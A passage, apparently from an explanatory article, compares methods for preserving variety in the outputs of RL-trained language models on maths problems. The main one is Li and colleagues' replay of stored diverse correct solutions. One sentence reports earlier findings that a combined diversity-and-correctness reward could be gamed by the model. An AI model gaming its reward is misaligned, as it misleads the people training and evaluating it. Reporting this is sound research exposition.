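The entropy bonus worked on the larger model but led the smaller one to write equations that were nearly all different and answers that were nearly all wrong. The determinant bonus made both models less accurate than before training. This may be partly because Li and colleagues paired it with a reward for correct answers, a combination that Chen and colleagues had found could be gamed.

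The last row is Li and colleagues' own method, which doesn't reward difference, so the model would gain nothing from irrelevant text. Before training, they sampled 128 solutions to each problem from the untrained model and stored up to three correct ones that differed most from each other. During training, they retaught the model a stored solution only if that solution had become less probable than it was at the start of training. On the larger model, this restored a little over 40% of the lost variety by all three measures and had the highest accuracy in the comparison.

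The stored solutions in effect give each problem several references, taken from the model's own valid outputs. They can preserve only what the model could already write. Li and colleagues tested them only on small models and on mathematics, where a program can verify each solution before it is stored. For stories or travel advice, a person or a judge would first have to decide which of the 128 answers were good.
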